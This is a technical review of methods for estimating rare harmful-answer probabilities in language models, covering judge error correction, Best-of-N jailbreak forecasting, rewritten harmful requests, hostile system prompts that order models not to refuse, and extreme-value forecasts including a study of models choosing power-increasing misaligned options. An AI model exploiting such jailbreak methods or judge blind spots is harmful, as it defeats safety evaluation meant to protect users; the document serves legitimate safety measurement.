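Their four models refused all 100 JailbreakBench requests under greedy decoding, but the harmful share of the small tree was 0.211 for Mistral 7B and 0.002 to 0.004 for the other three. These figures are not bounds on the harm probability of complete answers, because a judge that sees only eight tokens has to guess how the answer will continue. They do help rank prompts. Kapoor and colleagues compared them with the share of harmful answers among 100 full samples for 540 combinations of request and jailbreak template, and found rank correlations between 0.53 and 0.73, depending on the model.

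#### Sampling the open part

For long answers, a tester who needs a useful upper limit has to accept some chance of error, but can still use the part of the tree that the search has resolved. In the case with 0.95 harmless, 0.001 harmful and 0.049 open, the tester can draw answers only from the open part by choosing open beginnings in proportion to their likelihood and letting the model finish them. If 300 such answers are all harmless, at most 1 percent of the open part is harmful, with 95 percent confidence. The upper limit on the harm probability then falls from 0.05 to

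0.001 + 0.049 × 0.01 ≈ 0.0015

The lower limit of 0.001 is still certain, but the upper limit is now a confidence bound. If the search has resolved almost none of the probability, as with most 200-token answers, the open part is close to 1 and the upper limit is no better than one from plain sampling.

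## How errors of the harm judge enter the estimate

All these methods accept the judge's label for each answer, so even a proved bound can be wrong about harm. The harm probability is the probability that the judge J flags an answer, whereas a security team wants to know how often answers are harmful by the standard J is meant to approximate.

### From the true rate to the measured rate

Let p be the true rate, the probability that an answer is harmful by that standard, and m the measured rate, the probability that the judge flags it. The judge's sensitivity, s, is the share of harmful answers it flags. Its false-positive rate, f, is the share of harmless answers it flags. Then

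m = p × s + (1 − p) × f

and solving for p gives the correction

p = (m − f) / (s − f)

Rogan and Gladen published this correction in 1978. In *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025), Lee, Zeng and colleagues apply it to language models that grade answers. They show that the measured rate is too high when p is below f / (f + 1 − s) and too low when p is above it. For a judge with a sensitivity s of 0.9 and a false-positive rate f of 0.001, the two kinds of error cancel when the true rate p is about 1 percent.

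| True rate | Measured rate | Share of flagged answers that are harmful |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.0909 | 99% |
| 0.01 | 0.00999 | 90% |
| 0.001 | 0.0019 | 47% |
| 0.0001 | 0.00109 | 8% |
| 0.00001 | 0.00101 | 0.9% |
| 0 | 0.001 | 0% |

At a true rate of 10⁻⁵, the measured rate is about 100 times the true rate, and only one flagged answer in 112 is harmful. Misses matter little here, since a judge that caught half as many harmful answers would lower the measured rate by less than half a percent. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026) reaches the same conclusion for rare violations of content policies, where the relative error is roughly f/p, the judge's false positive rate divided by the true rate.

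### How precisely the false-positive rate must be known

In the rare case, the correction subtracts 0.001 from 0.00100899, so a small error in f causes a large error in the result. A tester who believed that f was 0.0009 would get an estimate 12 times the true value, and one who believed it was 0.0011 would get a negative probability.

Testers usually estimate s and f by comparing the judge's labels with human ones. If the judge labels n answers in the test, and humans check its labels on n₀ harmless and n₁ harmful answers, the variance that Lee and colleagues give is

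Variance of p̂ ≈ [ m(1 − m)/n + (1 − p)² × f(1 − f)/n₀ + p² × s(1 − s)/n₁ ] / (s − f)²

Even with unlimited test answers, 10,000 human-checked harmless answers would leave a standard error of 0.00035, which is 35 times the true rate. Reducing the standard error to half the true rate would take about 49 million human-checked harmless answers. The correction is practical for common outcomes. In one of Lee and colleagues' examples, about 200 human labels give an interval narrower than 10 percentage points, even though the judge has a false-positive rate of 30 percent.

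The same problem affects pass-or-fail thresholds. *Noisy but Valid* (2026) converts a limit α on the true rate into a limit on the measured rate, f + (s − f) × α, where f is the judge's false positive rate and s is its true positive rate. If the true limit is one in a million, the measured limit is 0.0010009, and a model that never gives a harmful answer would have a measured rate of 0.001.

Having humans read only the flagged answers takes far less work. Out of 10 million sampled answers, the judge would flag about 10,090, of which 90 are harmful. Reading them all gives the rate of harm that the judge catches, p × s, with a standard error of about 11 percent. The readers have to be very accurate. If they wrongly confirmed 1 percent of the 10,000 harmless answers flagged, they would add 100 false cases to the 90 real ones. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) makes the related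 point that errors in human labels carry over into the judge's estimated error rates.

If the judge missed ten harmful answers among almost 10 million unflagged ones, a human review of only the flagged answers would not find them. If humans read 3,000 of the unflagged answers at random and found no harm, they could only conclude, with about 95% confidence, that fewer than one in 1,000 is harmful. To estimate the judge's sensitivity, the share of harmful answers it flags, the tester needs answers already known to be harmful. An altered copy of the model can provide them, but the judge may recognize them more easily than the original model's harmful answers.

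### Judges compared with human labels

Recent studies that compare automated judges with human labels report very different error rates. *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) checked a set of three judges on 600 jailbreak attempts. Together they flagged 2.3 percent of the harmless answers and missed 23.6 percent of the harmful ones. They flagged 7.6 percent of harmless answers about chemical threats and below 3 percent in every other area, while the share of harmful answers they missed ranged from 11.4 percent in cybersecurity to 33 percent in biology. *SARSteer* (2025), which studies models that process audio, found the opposite pattern. Its judge flagged 43 of 314 safe answers (13.7 percent) and missed only 3 of 186 unsafe ones (1.6 percent).

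The choice of answers explains part of the variation in judges' measured accuracy. In *Attention-Guided Reward for Reinforcement Learning-based Jailbreak against Large Reasoning Models* (2026), GPT-4 agreed with the human majority on 96 of 100 answers. The human annotators almost always agreed with each other, so these were clear cases. Only 51 of the answers were harmless, so even a perfect score on them would leave a 95 percent upper limit of 5.7 percent on the false-positive rate. *Beyond Attack Success Rate* (2026) deliberately included many answers on which automatic judges disagreed. The human raters classified 108 of the 240 answers as ambiguous or partly compliant. On the 132 clear ones, GPT-4o was right 103 times and Llama Guard 102 times. The human ratings give no definite label for the ambiguous answers, so there is no true rate for the correction formula to recover on them.

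A judge's error rates can also change when only the style of the answers changes. Eiras, Zemour and colleagues (2025) found in *Know Thy Judge* that such changes could raise a judge's false negative rate by up to 24 percentage points on the same dataset. A model might therefore look safer after an update that changed only its tone.

A judge's error rates on jailbreak attempts may be far higher than its error rates on ordinary refusals, which are easy to recognize. In the survey by Angell and colleagues, there were 257 requests for which the StrongREJECT judge flagged none of the 10,000 answers sampled from Olmo-3-7B. With a false-positive rate of 0.001, it would have flagged about 2,570 of these 2.57 million answers. A tester should therefore measure the false-positive rate f on the tested model's own harmless answers to the tested prompts.

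### Searches that find the judge's mistakes

A judge that is very reliable on ordinary refusals can still be wrong about most of the answers it flags. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) used the fine-tuned StrongREJECT judge to screen answers from four open models under five kinds of attack, then had humans rate 6,642 of the answers it flagged. The raters found 1,437 of them harmful, or 22 percent. The paper prints 78 percent beside this count, evidently swapping the two shares. The raters counted an attempt to comply as harmful even if the content was wrong, which raised the judge's measured precision.

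The researchers then tested four other judges on a balanced subset of these answers. Their accuracy was often close to the 50 percent expected from guessing. The HarmBench judge, for example, was right on 45 percent of Llama 3.1 8B's answers to plain requests and 58 percent of those from the larger Gemma model. One judge had already wrongly flagged every harmless answer in the set, so these figures measure accuracy on the kind of answer that a search for flagged text tends to produce, rather than judges' accuracy in general.

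With enough attempts, a search will find a judge's mistakes even if they are rare. If a judge has an independent 0.1 percent chance of wrongly flagging each harmless answer, it will almost certainly flag at least one in 10,000. *A Coin Flip for Safety* included an attack called Best-of-N, which repeats a request with small random changes up to 10,000 times. In one comparison, Best-of-N had the highest reported success rate, but the lowest after the researchers multiplied each attack's rate by the share of its flagged answers that were really harmful.

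That correction discounts a request too heavily when it has several flagged answers. If each flagged answer independently has a 22 percent chance of being harmful, the chance that at least one of ten is harmful is 92 percent. The paper recommends collecting several flagged answers per request instead of stopping at the first.

Boa stops at the first flagged answer that meets its threshold. Because the judge's ratings also steer Boa's search, the search tends to favour text that the judge overrates. With about 9,700 texts per prompt and independent errors, a false-positive rate of one in 10,000 would produce a false alarm on 62 percent of prompts. Boa found nothing for 76 percent of prompts on Llama 3.1 8B, so its judge's false positives must be rarer than one in 10,000 or concentrated on certain prompts.

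A human reviewer can correct mistakes among the answers that the judge labeled harmful, such as the 31 that Boa found for Llama 3.1 8B. If one turns out to be harmless, the search on that prompt should resume, because Boa stopped before exploring the rest. The same review can keep a lower bound sound, provided the bound includes only the likelihoods of answers that the reviewer confirms are harmful.

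Missed harm is harder to correct because no reader sees it. If the judge labels a harmful answer harmless, Boa continues past it and moves similar branches to the back of the queue because of their low ratings. Even a sound upper bound can be lower than the true rate, because it counts missed answers as harmless. Humans can check for missed harm by reading a random sample of the model's unflagged answers.

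Adding more judges only partly helps because they often make the same mistakes. In *A Coin Flip for Safety*, a judge's accuracy could be as low as 17 percent on answers that the other three had all misjudged.

### Choosing the judge that finds the most

Lin and colleagues compared six judge configurations for Boa on Llama 2 7B, using language models from the Qwen 2.5 family and a simple word filter.

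| Judge | Jailbreak discovery rate |
|---|---|
| Word filter | 35.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 52.6% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-3B | 55.0% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-3B, compressed to 4 bits | 60.0% |
| Qwen2.5-3B, compressed to 4 bits | 65.0% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 70.0% |

They chose the last one as the default because it had the highest discovery rate. But a judge can raise this rate either by catching more harmful answers or by wrongly flagging more harmless ones, and a judge that flagged every answer would score 100 percent. The larger 7B model may have had a lower rate because it missed more harmful answers or because it wrongly flagged fewer harmless ones. The comparison reports no human labels, and only those could show which explanation is right.

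Lin and colleagues also take the drop from 70 to 65 percent under compression as evidence that precise scoring matters. But compression raised the Coder model's rate from 55 to 60 percent. Most of the rates are multiples of 5 percent, and 52.6 percent is 10 out of 19. These rates would fit a test of about 20 prompts, in which case each of the two changes is a difference of one prompt.

The main experiment, on 128 prompts, found harmful answers for 7.0 percent of prompts with the same model and the default judge. The appendix that reports the 70 percent does not explain this tenfold gap or state which prompts, decoding method or likelihood budget the comparison used. Easier prompts or a looser decoding method could explain the gap. Without these settings, the 70 percent is weak evidence about Llama 2's safety, but the spread from 35 to 70 percent shows that a discovery rate can depend strongly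 on the judge.

Lin and colleagues based their judge on one from *AdvPrefix* (2024), citing its high agreement with humans. That agreement was measured on 800 labelled answers, with Llama 3.1 70B as the judge. Boa's judge uses modified instructions and a model with 3 billion parameters, so the result may not apply to it.

Other researchers prioritize a low false-positive rate when choosing a judge. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) chose Llama Guard because it had the lowest false-positive rate on 100 human-labelled examples, even though GPT-4 agreed with the human labels more often. *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (2026) shows the trade-off by reporting both the false-positive rate and the share of real jailbreaks caught. High sensitivity justifies some false positives in a search whose findings humans will check, but if nobody will check a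 published rate, the false positives raise it uncorrected.

### Rankings and absolute thresholds

Wadhwa and colleagues acknowledge that BEAVER's guarantees hold only relative to the judge. They argue that benchmarks and red teams use the same judges, so "if the oracles are unreliable, all benchmarking is unreliable".

This defence is reasonable for the BEAVER experiments. They test whether more than 10 percent of answers are violations, and a false-positive rate of 0.1 percent hardly affects the result. BEAVER's standard search order depends on likelihood, so it does not favour answers that the judge overrates. In the privacy test, the judge only checks for addresses on a fixed list, so errors are unlikely.

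A judge's errors matter more when harm is rare. If 30 percent of the answers in a benchmark are harmful, a judge with a sensitivity of 0.9 and a false-positive rate of 0.001 would flag 27.1 percent of all answers, which is accurate enough for many purposes. The same judge could not support a proof that harm is rarer than one in a million, because it would flag one in 1,000 harmless answers.

A judge's errors do less damage to a ranking if they are the same for every model. For two models A and B,

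m_A − m_B = (s − f) × (p_A − p_B)

so the order stays correct as long as s exceeds f. Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, provide an example with three attacks on two models. They measured the share of requests for which at least one of 1,000 attempts succeeded, using the HarmBench classifier and a judge based on GPT-4.1-mini. The HarmBench classifier gave the higher rate in all six cases, by 0.7 to 9.6 percentage points. In the case with the largest gap, the rates were 97.6 and 88.0 percent, so the number of requests that resisted every attempt differed by a factor of five. Yet both judges ranked the three attacks in the same order on each model.

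Even if the judge has the same error rates on two models, its false alarms add noise that makes it hard to tell which model is harmful more often when harm is rare. To distinguish true rates of 1 and 2 in 100,000 at the usual 95 percent level, a tester would need about 1.2 million answers from each model with a perfect judge, and about 96 million with the judge in the example.

If the judge's error rates differ between models, it can rank them in the wrong order. In *AI Security Leaderboard*, the false-positive rate was 4.6 percent for Gemini 3.1 Pro and below 3 percent for every other model. The judge would therefore flag 4.6 percent of Gemini's answers even if none were harmful. At the judge's overall sensitivity of 76.4 percent, another model would need a true harm rate of at least 2.2 percent to be flagged as often.

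Correcting both models with the same error rates can make the comparison worse. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, studied this on exam questions, where the judge decides whether an answer is correct. On biology questions, s − f was about 0.3 higher for Qwen 2.5 7B than for Gemma 3 12B, and a shared correction ranked two models in the wrong order with high confidence. Fiedler therefore recommends estimating s − f separately for each model before relying on a shared correction, which requires human labels for every model compared.

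## From one prompt to many prompts and many attempts

A harm probability describes one prompt under one decoding method. Security teams usually have to assess broader risks, such as those from a service that handles millions of prompts or an attacker who sends the same request repeatedly.

If a service gives one answer to each prompt and the prompts arrive at random from a population, the arithmetic for repeated answers to one prompt still applies, with the population's average harm probability in place of p. With an average of one in a million, a million prompts produce one harmful answer on average and have a 63 percent chance of producing at least one. Angell and colleagues treat these two figures as equal in a footnote. At a billion prompts a day, the same average produces about 1,000 harmful answers daily. To keep the chance of any harmful answer among a billion below 5 percent, the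 average harm probability would have to be about 5 × 10⁻¹¹ or lower. Showing this with plain sampling would take about 58 billion harmless answers, or 58 days of the service's traffic.

These figures depend only on the average risk, but how that risk is spread across prompts matters when someone repeats the same request. The evenly risky model and the all-or-nothing model from the first section both average 1.5 percent. After 100 attempts at each prompt, the evenly risky model has given at least one harmful answer to 78 percent of the prompts, while the figure for the all-or-nothing model is still 1.5 percent. For a given average, differences in risk between prompts always slow the growth of this percentage, because the vulnerable prompts produce harm in the first few attempts and the remaining ones are less likely than average to produce it.

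### A power law for repeated attempts

The attack success rate at N attempts is the share of harmful requests that get a harmful answer in at least one of N attempts. Hughes and colleagues reported in December 2024 that the negative logarithm of this rate falls roughly as a power of N. Feng and colleagues derive a similar law from an assumption about how requests differ, and use it in a forecasting method called SABER.

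They give each request its own success probability θ per attempt. An attempt includes the attacker's choice of prompt, the model's answer and the judge's verdict, all of which may be random. θ is therefore an average over the prompts that the attack might generate for a request, not the harm probability of one fixed prompt. SABER assumes that θ follows a Beta distribution across requests, with a density proportional to

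θ^(α−1) × (1 − θ)^(β−1)

A request with success probability θ resists N attempts with probability (1 − θ)ᴺ. Averaging this over the Beta distribution gives

Share of requests that resist N attempts = Γ(α+β) × Γ(β+N) / (Γ(β) × Γ(α+β+N))

where Γ is the gamma function, which extends factorials to fractions. For large N this becomes a power law:

Success rate at N attempts ≈ 1 − C × N^(−α), with C = Γ(α+β) / Γ(β)

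The requests that have produced no harmful answer after N attempts are mostly those with θ below about 1/N. Under a Beta distribution, the share of requests with θ below a small value v is proportional to v^α, so α determines how fast the share of requests with no harmful answer falls as N grows.

Feng and colleagues use α = 0.4 and β = 4 in a simulation. With these values, the average success rate for one attempt is 0.4/4.4, or 9.1 percent. C is Γ(4.4)/Γ(4) = 10.14/6 = 1.69, so the rate at 1,000 attempts is 1 − 1.69 × 1000^(−0.4), or about 89 percent.

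| Attempts per request | Success rate under Beta(0.4, 4) | Success rate if every request had θ = 0.091 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9% | 9% |
| 10 | 41% | 61% |
| 100 | 74% | over 99.9% |
| 1,000 | 89% | over 99.9% |
| 10,000 | 96% | over 99.9% |

Once N is large, each tenfold increase in attempts leaves about 40 percent of the resisting requests unbroken, since 10^(−0.4) = 0.398. With α = 0.8 it would leave only 16 percent, so a larger α means faster growth. One sentence in the paper says the opposite, but it contradicts the paper's own formula for the number of attempts needed to reach a target rate τ from a measured rate at n attempts:

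N = n × ((1 − rate at n) / (1 − τ))^(1/α)

If 20 percent of requests have resisted 200 attempts each, reducing that share to 5 percent takes a total of 6,400 attempts per request with α = 0.4, but about 1,130 with α = 0.8.

### Predicting 1,000 attempts from 100

To estimate α, the tester makes n attempts at each request, counts the successes, and finds the α and β under which those counts are most probable. The version of SABER that usually worked best then starts from the measured success rate at n attempts, the "anchor":

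Predicted rate at N = 1 − (1 − rate at n) × (n/N)^α

In the worked example, a rate of 73.6 percent at 100 attempts gives a forecast of 1 − 0.264 × 0.398, or 89.5 percent, at 1,000 attempts. The anchored version does not need β, and using the measured rate partly corrects for a poor fit of the Beta distribution.

Feng and colleagues tested it on 159 harmful requests from HarmBench, using Llama 3.1 8B and GPT-4.1-mini with the three attacks and two judges from the previous section's comparison. They used 100 attempts per request to predict the success rate at 1,000 attempts. Across the 12 combinations of attack, judge and model, the average error was 1.66 percentage points, compared with 12.04 for a baseline that treats each request's observed success rate as its true one. The baseline errs because it predicts that any request with no success in 100 attempts will never succeed.

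This is good evidence for forecasts ten times beyond the data. In half of the combinations, though, the true rate was above 97 percent, which left little room to overestimate it. The largest error, 6 points, was an underestimate. SABER predicted that the model would resist 17.5 percent of requests, but it resisted only 11.4 percent. The method also needs enough requests, since the average error rose from 1.7 points with 159 requests to 2.9 points with 40.

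The attack that looks most dangerous can depend on the number of attempts. Against GPT-4.1-mini, randomly altering letters in the request succeeded less often at one attempt than using a model trained to write adversarial endings. According to the HarmBench classifier, the random alterations overtook the trained model at 15 attempts and reached a 93 percent success rate at 1,000, compared with 75 percent for the trained model.

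Forecasts for much larger numbers of attempts depend on the Beta assumption, under which every request eventually produces a harmful answer. But top-p sampling can reduce the probability of harm to exactly zero for some requests. If this were true of 5 percent of requests, the real curve would level off at 95 percent while the forecast continued towards 100 percent. A hundred attempts per request can hardly distinguish the two cases, because a request with a 0.0001 probability of harm per attempt also has a 99 percent chance of producing no harmful answer in a hundred attempts.

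### The same request in other words

Users phrase the same request differently even when they aren't attacking the model. Angell and colleagues had the language model Grok-3 write 25 harmless-looking rewrites of each of 309 harmful requests. The rewrites kept the meaning and contained no jailbreak. The researchers then used importance sampling to estimate the probability of a harmful answer to each wording. This probability often varied by several orders of magnitude across wordings of the same request, such as one about spreading xenophobia.

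| Model | Original wording | Most harmful of 25 rewrites |
|---|---|---|
| Phi-4 | 9.3 × 10⁻⁷ | 0.19 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.3 × 10⁻⁷ | 0.28 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 2.0 × 10⁻⁴ | 0.45 |

Choosing the highest of 25 noisy estimates tends to give an overestimate, but Angell and colleagues also drew plain samples for the rewrites with the highest estimates, and the results agreed. The tiny values for the original wordings are less certain because importance sampling can miss common kinds of harm. But even if Llama's value were 0.0003, the upper limit after 10,000 harmless plain answers, the rewrite would be more than 900 times as likely to produce harm.

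We can therefore infer little about the request from a low harm probability for one wording. If users were equally likely to choose each of these 26 wordings, and Llama's harm probability were 28 percent for one and negligible for the others, the average would be 1.1 percent, more than 80,000 times the estimate for the original wording.

### Forecasting the worst prompt

A tester who has estimated the harm probability for a random sample of prompts can use it to predict the worst case among new ones. Let F(τ) be the share of the population with a harm probability of at most τ. Then

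Pr(worst of n new prompts exceeds τ) = 1 − F(τ)ⁿ

Angell and colleagues tested this formula on all 7,725 rewrites. They used a random 30 percent to predict the worst case among the remaining 70 percent, and report that the predictions were reliable at several thresholds. But a random split puts rewrites of almost every request into both groups, so the test shows only that the method can predict the results for new wordings of requests already in the sample. Testing it on new requests would require holding out all 25 rewrites of some requests.

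The formula also fails if the tester estimates F(τ) as the share of tested prompts at or below τ and no tested prompt exceeds τ. That share is then 1, so the predicted risk is zero for any number of new prompts. To estimate the risk beyond the worst tested prompt, the tester needs a model of the tail.

#### A straight line through the ten worst prompts

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, take this model from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maxima. They convert each prompt's probability p of producing the behaviour into a score:

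ψ = −ln(−ln p)

For many distributions, the logarithm of the share of prompts above a high score falls approximately along a straight line:

ln(share of prompts with a score above ψ) = aψ + b

The method fits a and b to the ten highest scores in the test set. Setting the share to 1/n gives the score that about one prompt in n exceeds:

ψₙ = −(ln n + b) / a

The paper prints ln n − b here, which does not follow from its previous line. Converted back into probabilities, the straight line means that −ln p shrinks by a constant factor each time n grows tenfold. Suppose one prompt in 100 has a probability above 10⁻⁶ and one in 1,000 has a probability above 10⁻⁴. The exponent has shrunk by a third, from 6 to 4, so the forecast continues to shrink it by a third:

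| Number of prompts | Exponent | Forecast for the worst prompt |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 6 | 0.000001 (measured) |
| 1,000 | 4 | 0.0001 (measured) |
| 10,000 | 2.67 | 0.002 |
| 100,000 | 1.78 | 0.017 |

#### How accurate the forecasts were

Jones and colleagues used a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet without the usual refusals to write 100,000 queries for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and the base models of both, using 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the results for much larger sets. Their baseline fitted a normal distribution to all the scores, so it relied mostly on typical prompts. The table gives average errors in orders of magnitude.

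| Quantity | Straight-line forecast | Baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Highest probability among 10,000 to 90,000 queries | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Share of queries above a set probability | 0.76 to 0.84 | 3.31 to 4.04 |
| Chance of at least one match with one answer per query, forecast from 1,000 queries | 1.3 | 2.5 |

An error of 1.7 orders of magnitude is a factor of 50. The forecasts of the highest probability were within a factor of ten 72 percent of the time. If both figures cover the same forecasts, the other 28 percent were wrong by at least 3.5 orders of magnitude on average. The method underestimated the highest probability 34 percent of the time, versus 72 percent for the baseline, so its errors were more often false alarms.

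Most of these experiments saved computation by measuring substitutes for the harm probability. The first and third rows of the table use the response likelihood of one particular harmful sentence, and the second uses the probability of a keyword after the model has been given the start of that sentence. Both can be far from the total probability of all harmful answers. Angell and colleagues developed their importance-sampling estimates partly to replace such substitutes.

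In a smaller experiment that came closer to measuring harm itself, Jones and colleagues sampled 100 or 500 answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku to each of 10,000 queries and counted the answers that contained the keyword. The average error for the worst query fell to 0.17 orders of magnitude, and the method correctly predicted in 75 percent of cases whether the highest probability would exceed one half. But the smallest nonzero estimate from 100 answers is 0.01, so these forecasts covered a much narrower range, where large errors in orders of magnitude are less likely.

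The method also worked without hostile users. Jones and colleagues generated 100,000 system prompts for ordinary roles, such as a sales or medical assistant, and measured how likely Claude 3.5 Sonnet was to choose a misaligned option in multiple-choice questions, for example one that would increase its power. The method's average error in forecasting the highest probability was 0.05, compared with 0.12 for the baseline. Its advantage was much smaller on questions where no tested system prompt had made the misaligned option more likely than not, which are the cases where a developer most needs a forecast. There, its average error was 0.14, compared with 0.18 for the baseline.

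Jones and colleagues tested forecasts for sets up to three orders of magnitude larger than the test set, and they expect the method to extend to billions of queries. Going from 1,000 queries to a billion means extrapolating over six orders of magnitude. In the worked example, the line predicts that the worst of a billion prompts has a 0.45 probability of producing a harmful answer. The forecast always approaches 1 as the number of prompts grows, even if the model's real probabilities never exceed 0.01.

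#### When users or attackers change

All these forecasts assume that the test prompts and the later prompts come from the same population. Jones and colleagues did not test what happens when the populations differ, but they note that attackers may adapt to the model and users may find new applications for it. Feng and colleagues similarly warn that α and β describe only one combination of requests, attack, model and judge.

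Suppose someone publishes a new jailbreak after the test, and it then appears in one prompt in 10,000 and produces a harmful answer with probability 0.1. It adds 10⁻⁵ to the average probability of harm, or ten harmful answers per million prompts. More precise estimates from the earlier test would not have revealed this. Even if the jailbreak had already been in use, a test set of 1,000 random prompts would have had only about a 10 percent chance of including it. Jones and colleagues suggest collecting test prompts from past use or a small trial release, and updating the forecast during deployment. This helps with gradual changes, but a new attack affects the forecast only after it appears in the data.

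### Random prompts and a fixed output

Some research on rare outputs puts all the randomness in the prompt. Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, asked how often a random prompt makes a model produce a particular token under greedy decoding:

Pr(target token) = Σ_x Pr(x) × (1 if the greedy output for x is the target, otherwise 0)

A service's average harm probability has the same form, but with each prompt's harm probability in place of the 1 or 0. Sampling can produce harmful answers that greedy decoding does not, so an estimate of one quantity cannot be used as an estimate of the other.

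Wu and Hilton tested models with one, two and four layers on eight artificial prompt populations whose tokens were drawn independently. They chose target tokens with probabilities between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁵, as estimated from 4.3 billion random prompts, and allowed each estimation method only 65,536 model calls. Two methods used importance sampling to search for prompts that produce the target. Two others instead extrapolated from the model's internal activations or output scores. The better extrapolation method split each activation into two uncorrelated parts and recombined parts from different prompts, which turned 65,536 activations into 4.3 billion artificial ones. Importance sampling generally gave the best results, and both approaches beat plain sampling.

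Parulekar and Liu returned to this benchmark in 2026 with a method called multilevel splitting. Each activation receives a score, the margin by which the target token beats its strongest rival or falls short of it. The program then works in levels:

1. Start with a set of typical activations and set a threshold on the score.
2. Record the share of activations above the threshold and discard the rest.
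3. Copy the survivors and move the copies in small random steps, rejecting any step that falls below the threshold.
4. Raise the threshold and repeat until the target token wins.

Multiplying the recorded shares gives an estimate of the probability. The random steps follow a distribution fitted to ordinary activations, which keeps the copies close to the activations that real prompts produce.

For an estimate e of a true probability p, the adjustable score that Parulekar and Liu use to compare methods is

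loss = ∫ (t − p) / (t + ε)ᶜ dt, from t = p to t = e

The small constant ε keeps the score finite at zero, and c sets the penalty for underestimates relative to overestimates. With ε close to zero and the paper's adjustment for rarity, an estimate ten times too low or ten times too high has a loss of 2.96 when c = 1.5. When c = 2, the loss is 6.70 for the low estimate and 1.40 for the high one. The score is "proper", meaning forecasters minimize their expected loss by reporting the probability they believe.

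At c = 1.5, multilevel splitting beat every earlier method on the one-layer and four-layer models and roughly tied with the recombination method on the two-layer model. At c = 2, recombination did better because it tends to overestimate. Importance sampling often found no prompt that produced the rarest tokens and returned zero. Wu and Hilton had kept zeros from ruining the score by adjusting their estimates with a formula fitted to the true probabilities. A tester who does not know the true probability cannot make this adjustment.

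These results show that an estimator can estimate the probability of very rare events without finding a prompt that causes them. They do not yet show that it works for harmful answers, because the models are tiny, the event is a single token, and some of the activations the program reaches may not correspond to any possible text. The reference values are also uncertain at the lower end, where a probability of 10⁻⁹ is based on about four occurrences.

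### Certificates over a distribution of prompts

BEAVER can prove that more than 10 percent of a model's answers to a single prompt violate a rule. Wadhwa and colleagues extend such proofs to a population of prompts by sampling. They define the population, draw 300 prompts from it at random, and count how many BEAVER proves risky in this sense. From this count, they compute a 95 percent Clopper-Pearson interval for the share of the whole population that BEAVER would prove risky. BEAVER does not sample answers, so the only statistical uncertainty comes from the choice of prompts.

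Each population combines 32 or 50 basic requests with 100 to 200 hostile system prompts per request, for a total of 4,096 to 10,000 prompts. A program generated the system prompts from a bank of role descriptions and randomly inserted extra instructions, such as an order not to refuse.

| Model | Privacy | Insecure code | Toxicity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 45.2–56.8% | 29.0–40.0% | 13.8–22.8% |
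| Gemma-3-12B | 42.6–54.1% | 33.4–44.8% | 90.3–96.1% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 48.2–59.7% | 34.4–45.8% | 83.0–90.9% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 46.5–58.1% | 27.1–37.9% | 25.8–36.6% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 44.5–56.1% | 45.9–57.4% | 89.5–95.6% |

According to the paper's introduction, at least 42 percent of the hostile contexts are risky for every model and task. The table supports this only for privacy, as the later discussion of the results correctly states.

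BEAVER counts undecided prompts as not risky, so the lower end of each interval is also a valid lower limit on the share of prompts that are truly risky, but the upper end may be too low. For insecure code, BEAVER proved 120 prompts risky for Qwen2.5-14B and left 161 undecided. If all the undecided prompts were risky, the count would be 281 and the upper limit would be 96.1 percent. The true share could therefore be anywhere from 34.4 to 96.1 percent.

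Certifying that risky prompts are rare would be much harder. To show with 95 percent confidence that fewer than one prompt in 1,000 is risky, a tester would need about 3,000 random prompts, all proved safe. Checking them for insecure code would take only about four hours on one processor, at roughly five seconds per prompt. Proving them all safe is the obstacle, because BEAVER left 40 to 54 percent of the insecure-code prompts undecided, depending on the model.

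A certificate also covers only the population the tester defined. These populations contain new combinations of the same 32 or 50 requests, so the intervals do not apply to other requests or to kinds of system prompt missing from the bank. A company that adopts a model can repeat the procedure with prompts from its own service if it can access the token probabilities.

Counting risky prompts discards information that a company would need to predict the number of harmful answers. From the certificate for Gemma-3-12B on privacy, it could conclude only that 42.6 percent of prompts leak an address more than 10 percent of the time, which gives an average leak rate above 4 percent. BEAVER's lower bounds for the individual prompts average 46 percent. Allowing for the random choice of 300 prompts with the inequality

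average over the population ≥ average over the sample − √(ln(1/0.05) / (2 × 300))

gives a 95 percent lower limit of about 39 percent. One answer to each of 1,000 random prompts from this population would therefore leak at least 390 addresses on average, whereas the certificate alone guarantees only about 43.

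## What an estimate can guarantee in a security assessment

Suppose a developer has measured a harm probability and found it below a chosen limit. To conclude that the system is secure enough, the developer needs six further premises:

1. The tested prompts cover those that attackers will use.
2. The deployed system uses the decoding method from the test.
3. The weights and the filters around the model stay the same.
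4. Attackers have a limited number of attempts.
5. The model is no more dangerous in long conversations and agent tasks than in the short exchanges tested.
6. The limit reflects how severe the harm is.

A more precise estimate does not make any of these premises more likely to be true. Even the starting point, that the harm probability is below the limit, is more or less well supported depending on the estimation method.

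### What each kind of result establishes

Every row of this table assumes that the judge's errors are small compared with the limit.

| Result | What it establishes | How certain | Condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| One harmless greedy answer | The model's greedy answer to this prompt is harmless | Certain for that run | Users also get greedy decoding, with the same rounding |
| n sampled answers, none harmful | The harm probability is below about 3/n | 95% confidence | The answers are independent and the tester fixed n in advance |
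| Importance sampling | An estimate, and a lower limit of one twentieth of it | 95% confidence for the lower limit, no useful upper limit | For an accurate estimate, the proposal often produces every common kind of harmful answer |
| Oracle: Sat | The harm probability is at least the witness's likelihood | Certain | The witness really is harmful |
| Oracle: Unsat | No single harmful answer reaches the threshold | Certain only for a complete search | The search drops no branch that could still qualify, which Boa's printed algorithm can do |
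| Oracle: Timeout | The search found no qualifying answer in the time allowed | No stated confidence | None, because it sets no limit on the harm probability |
| Sound bounds | The harm probability lies between two limits | Certain | The service has the same token probabilities and settings as the test |
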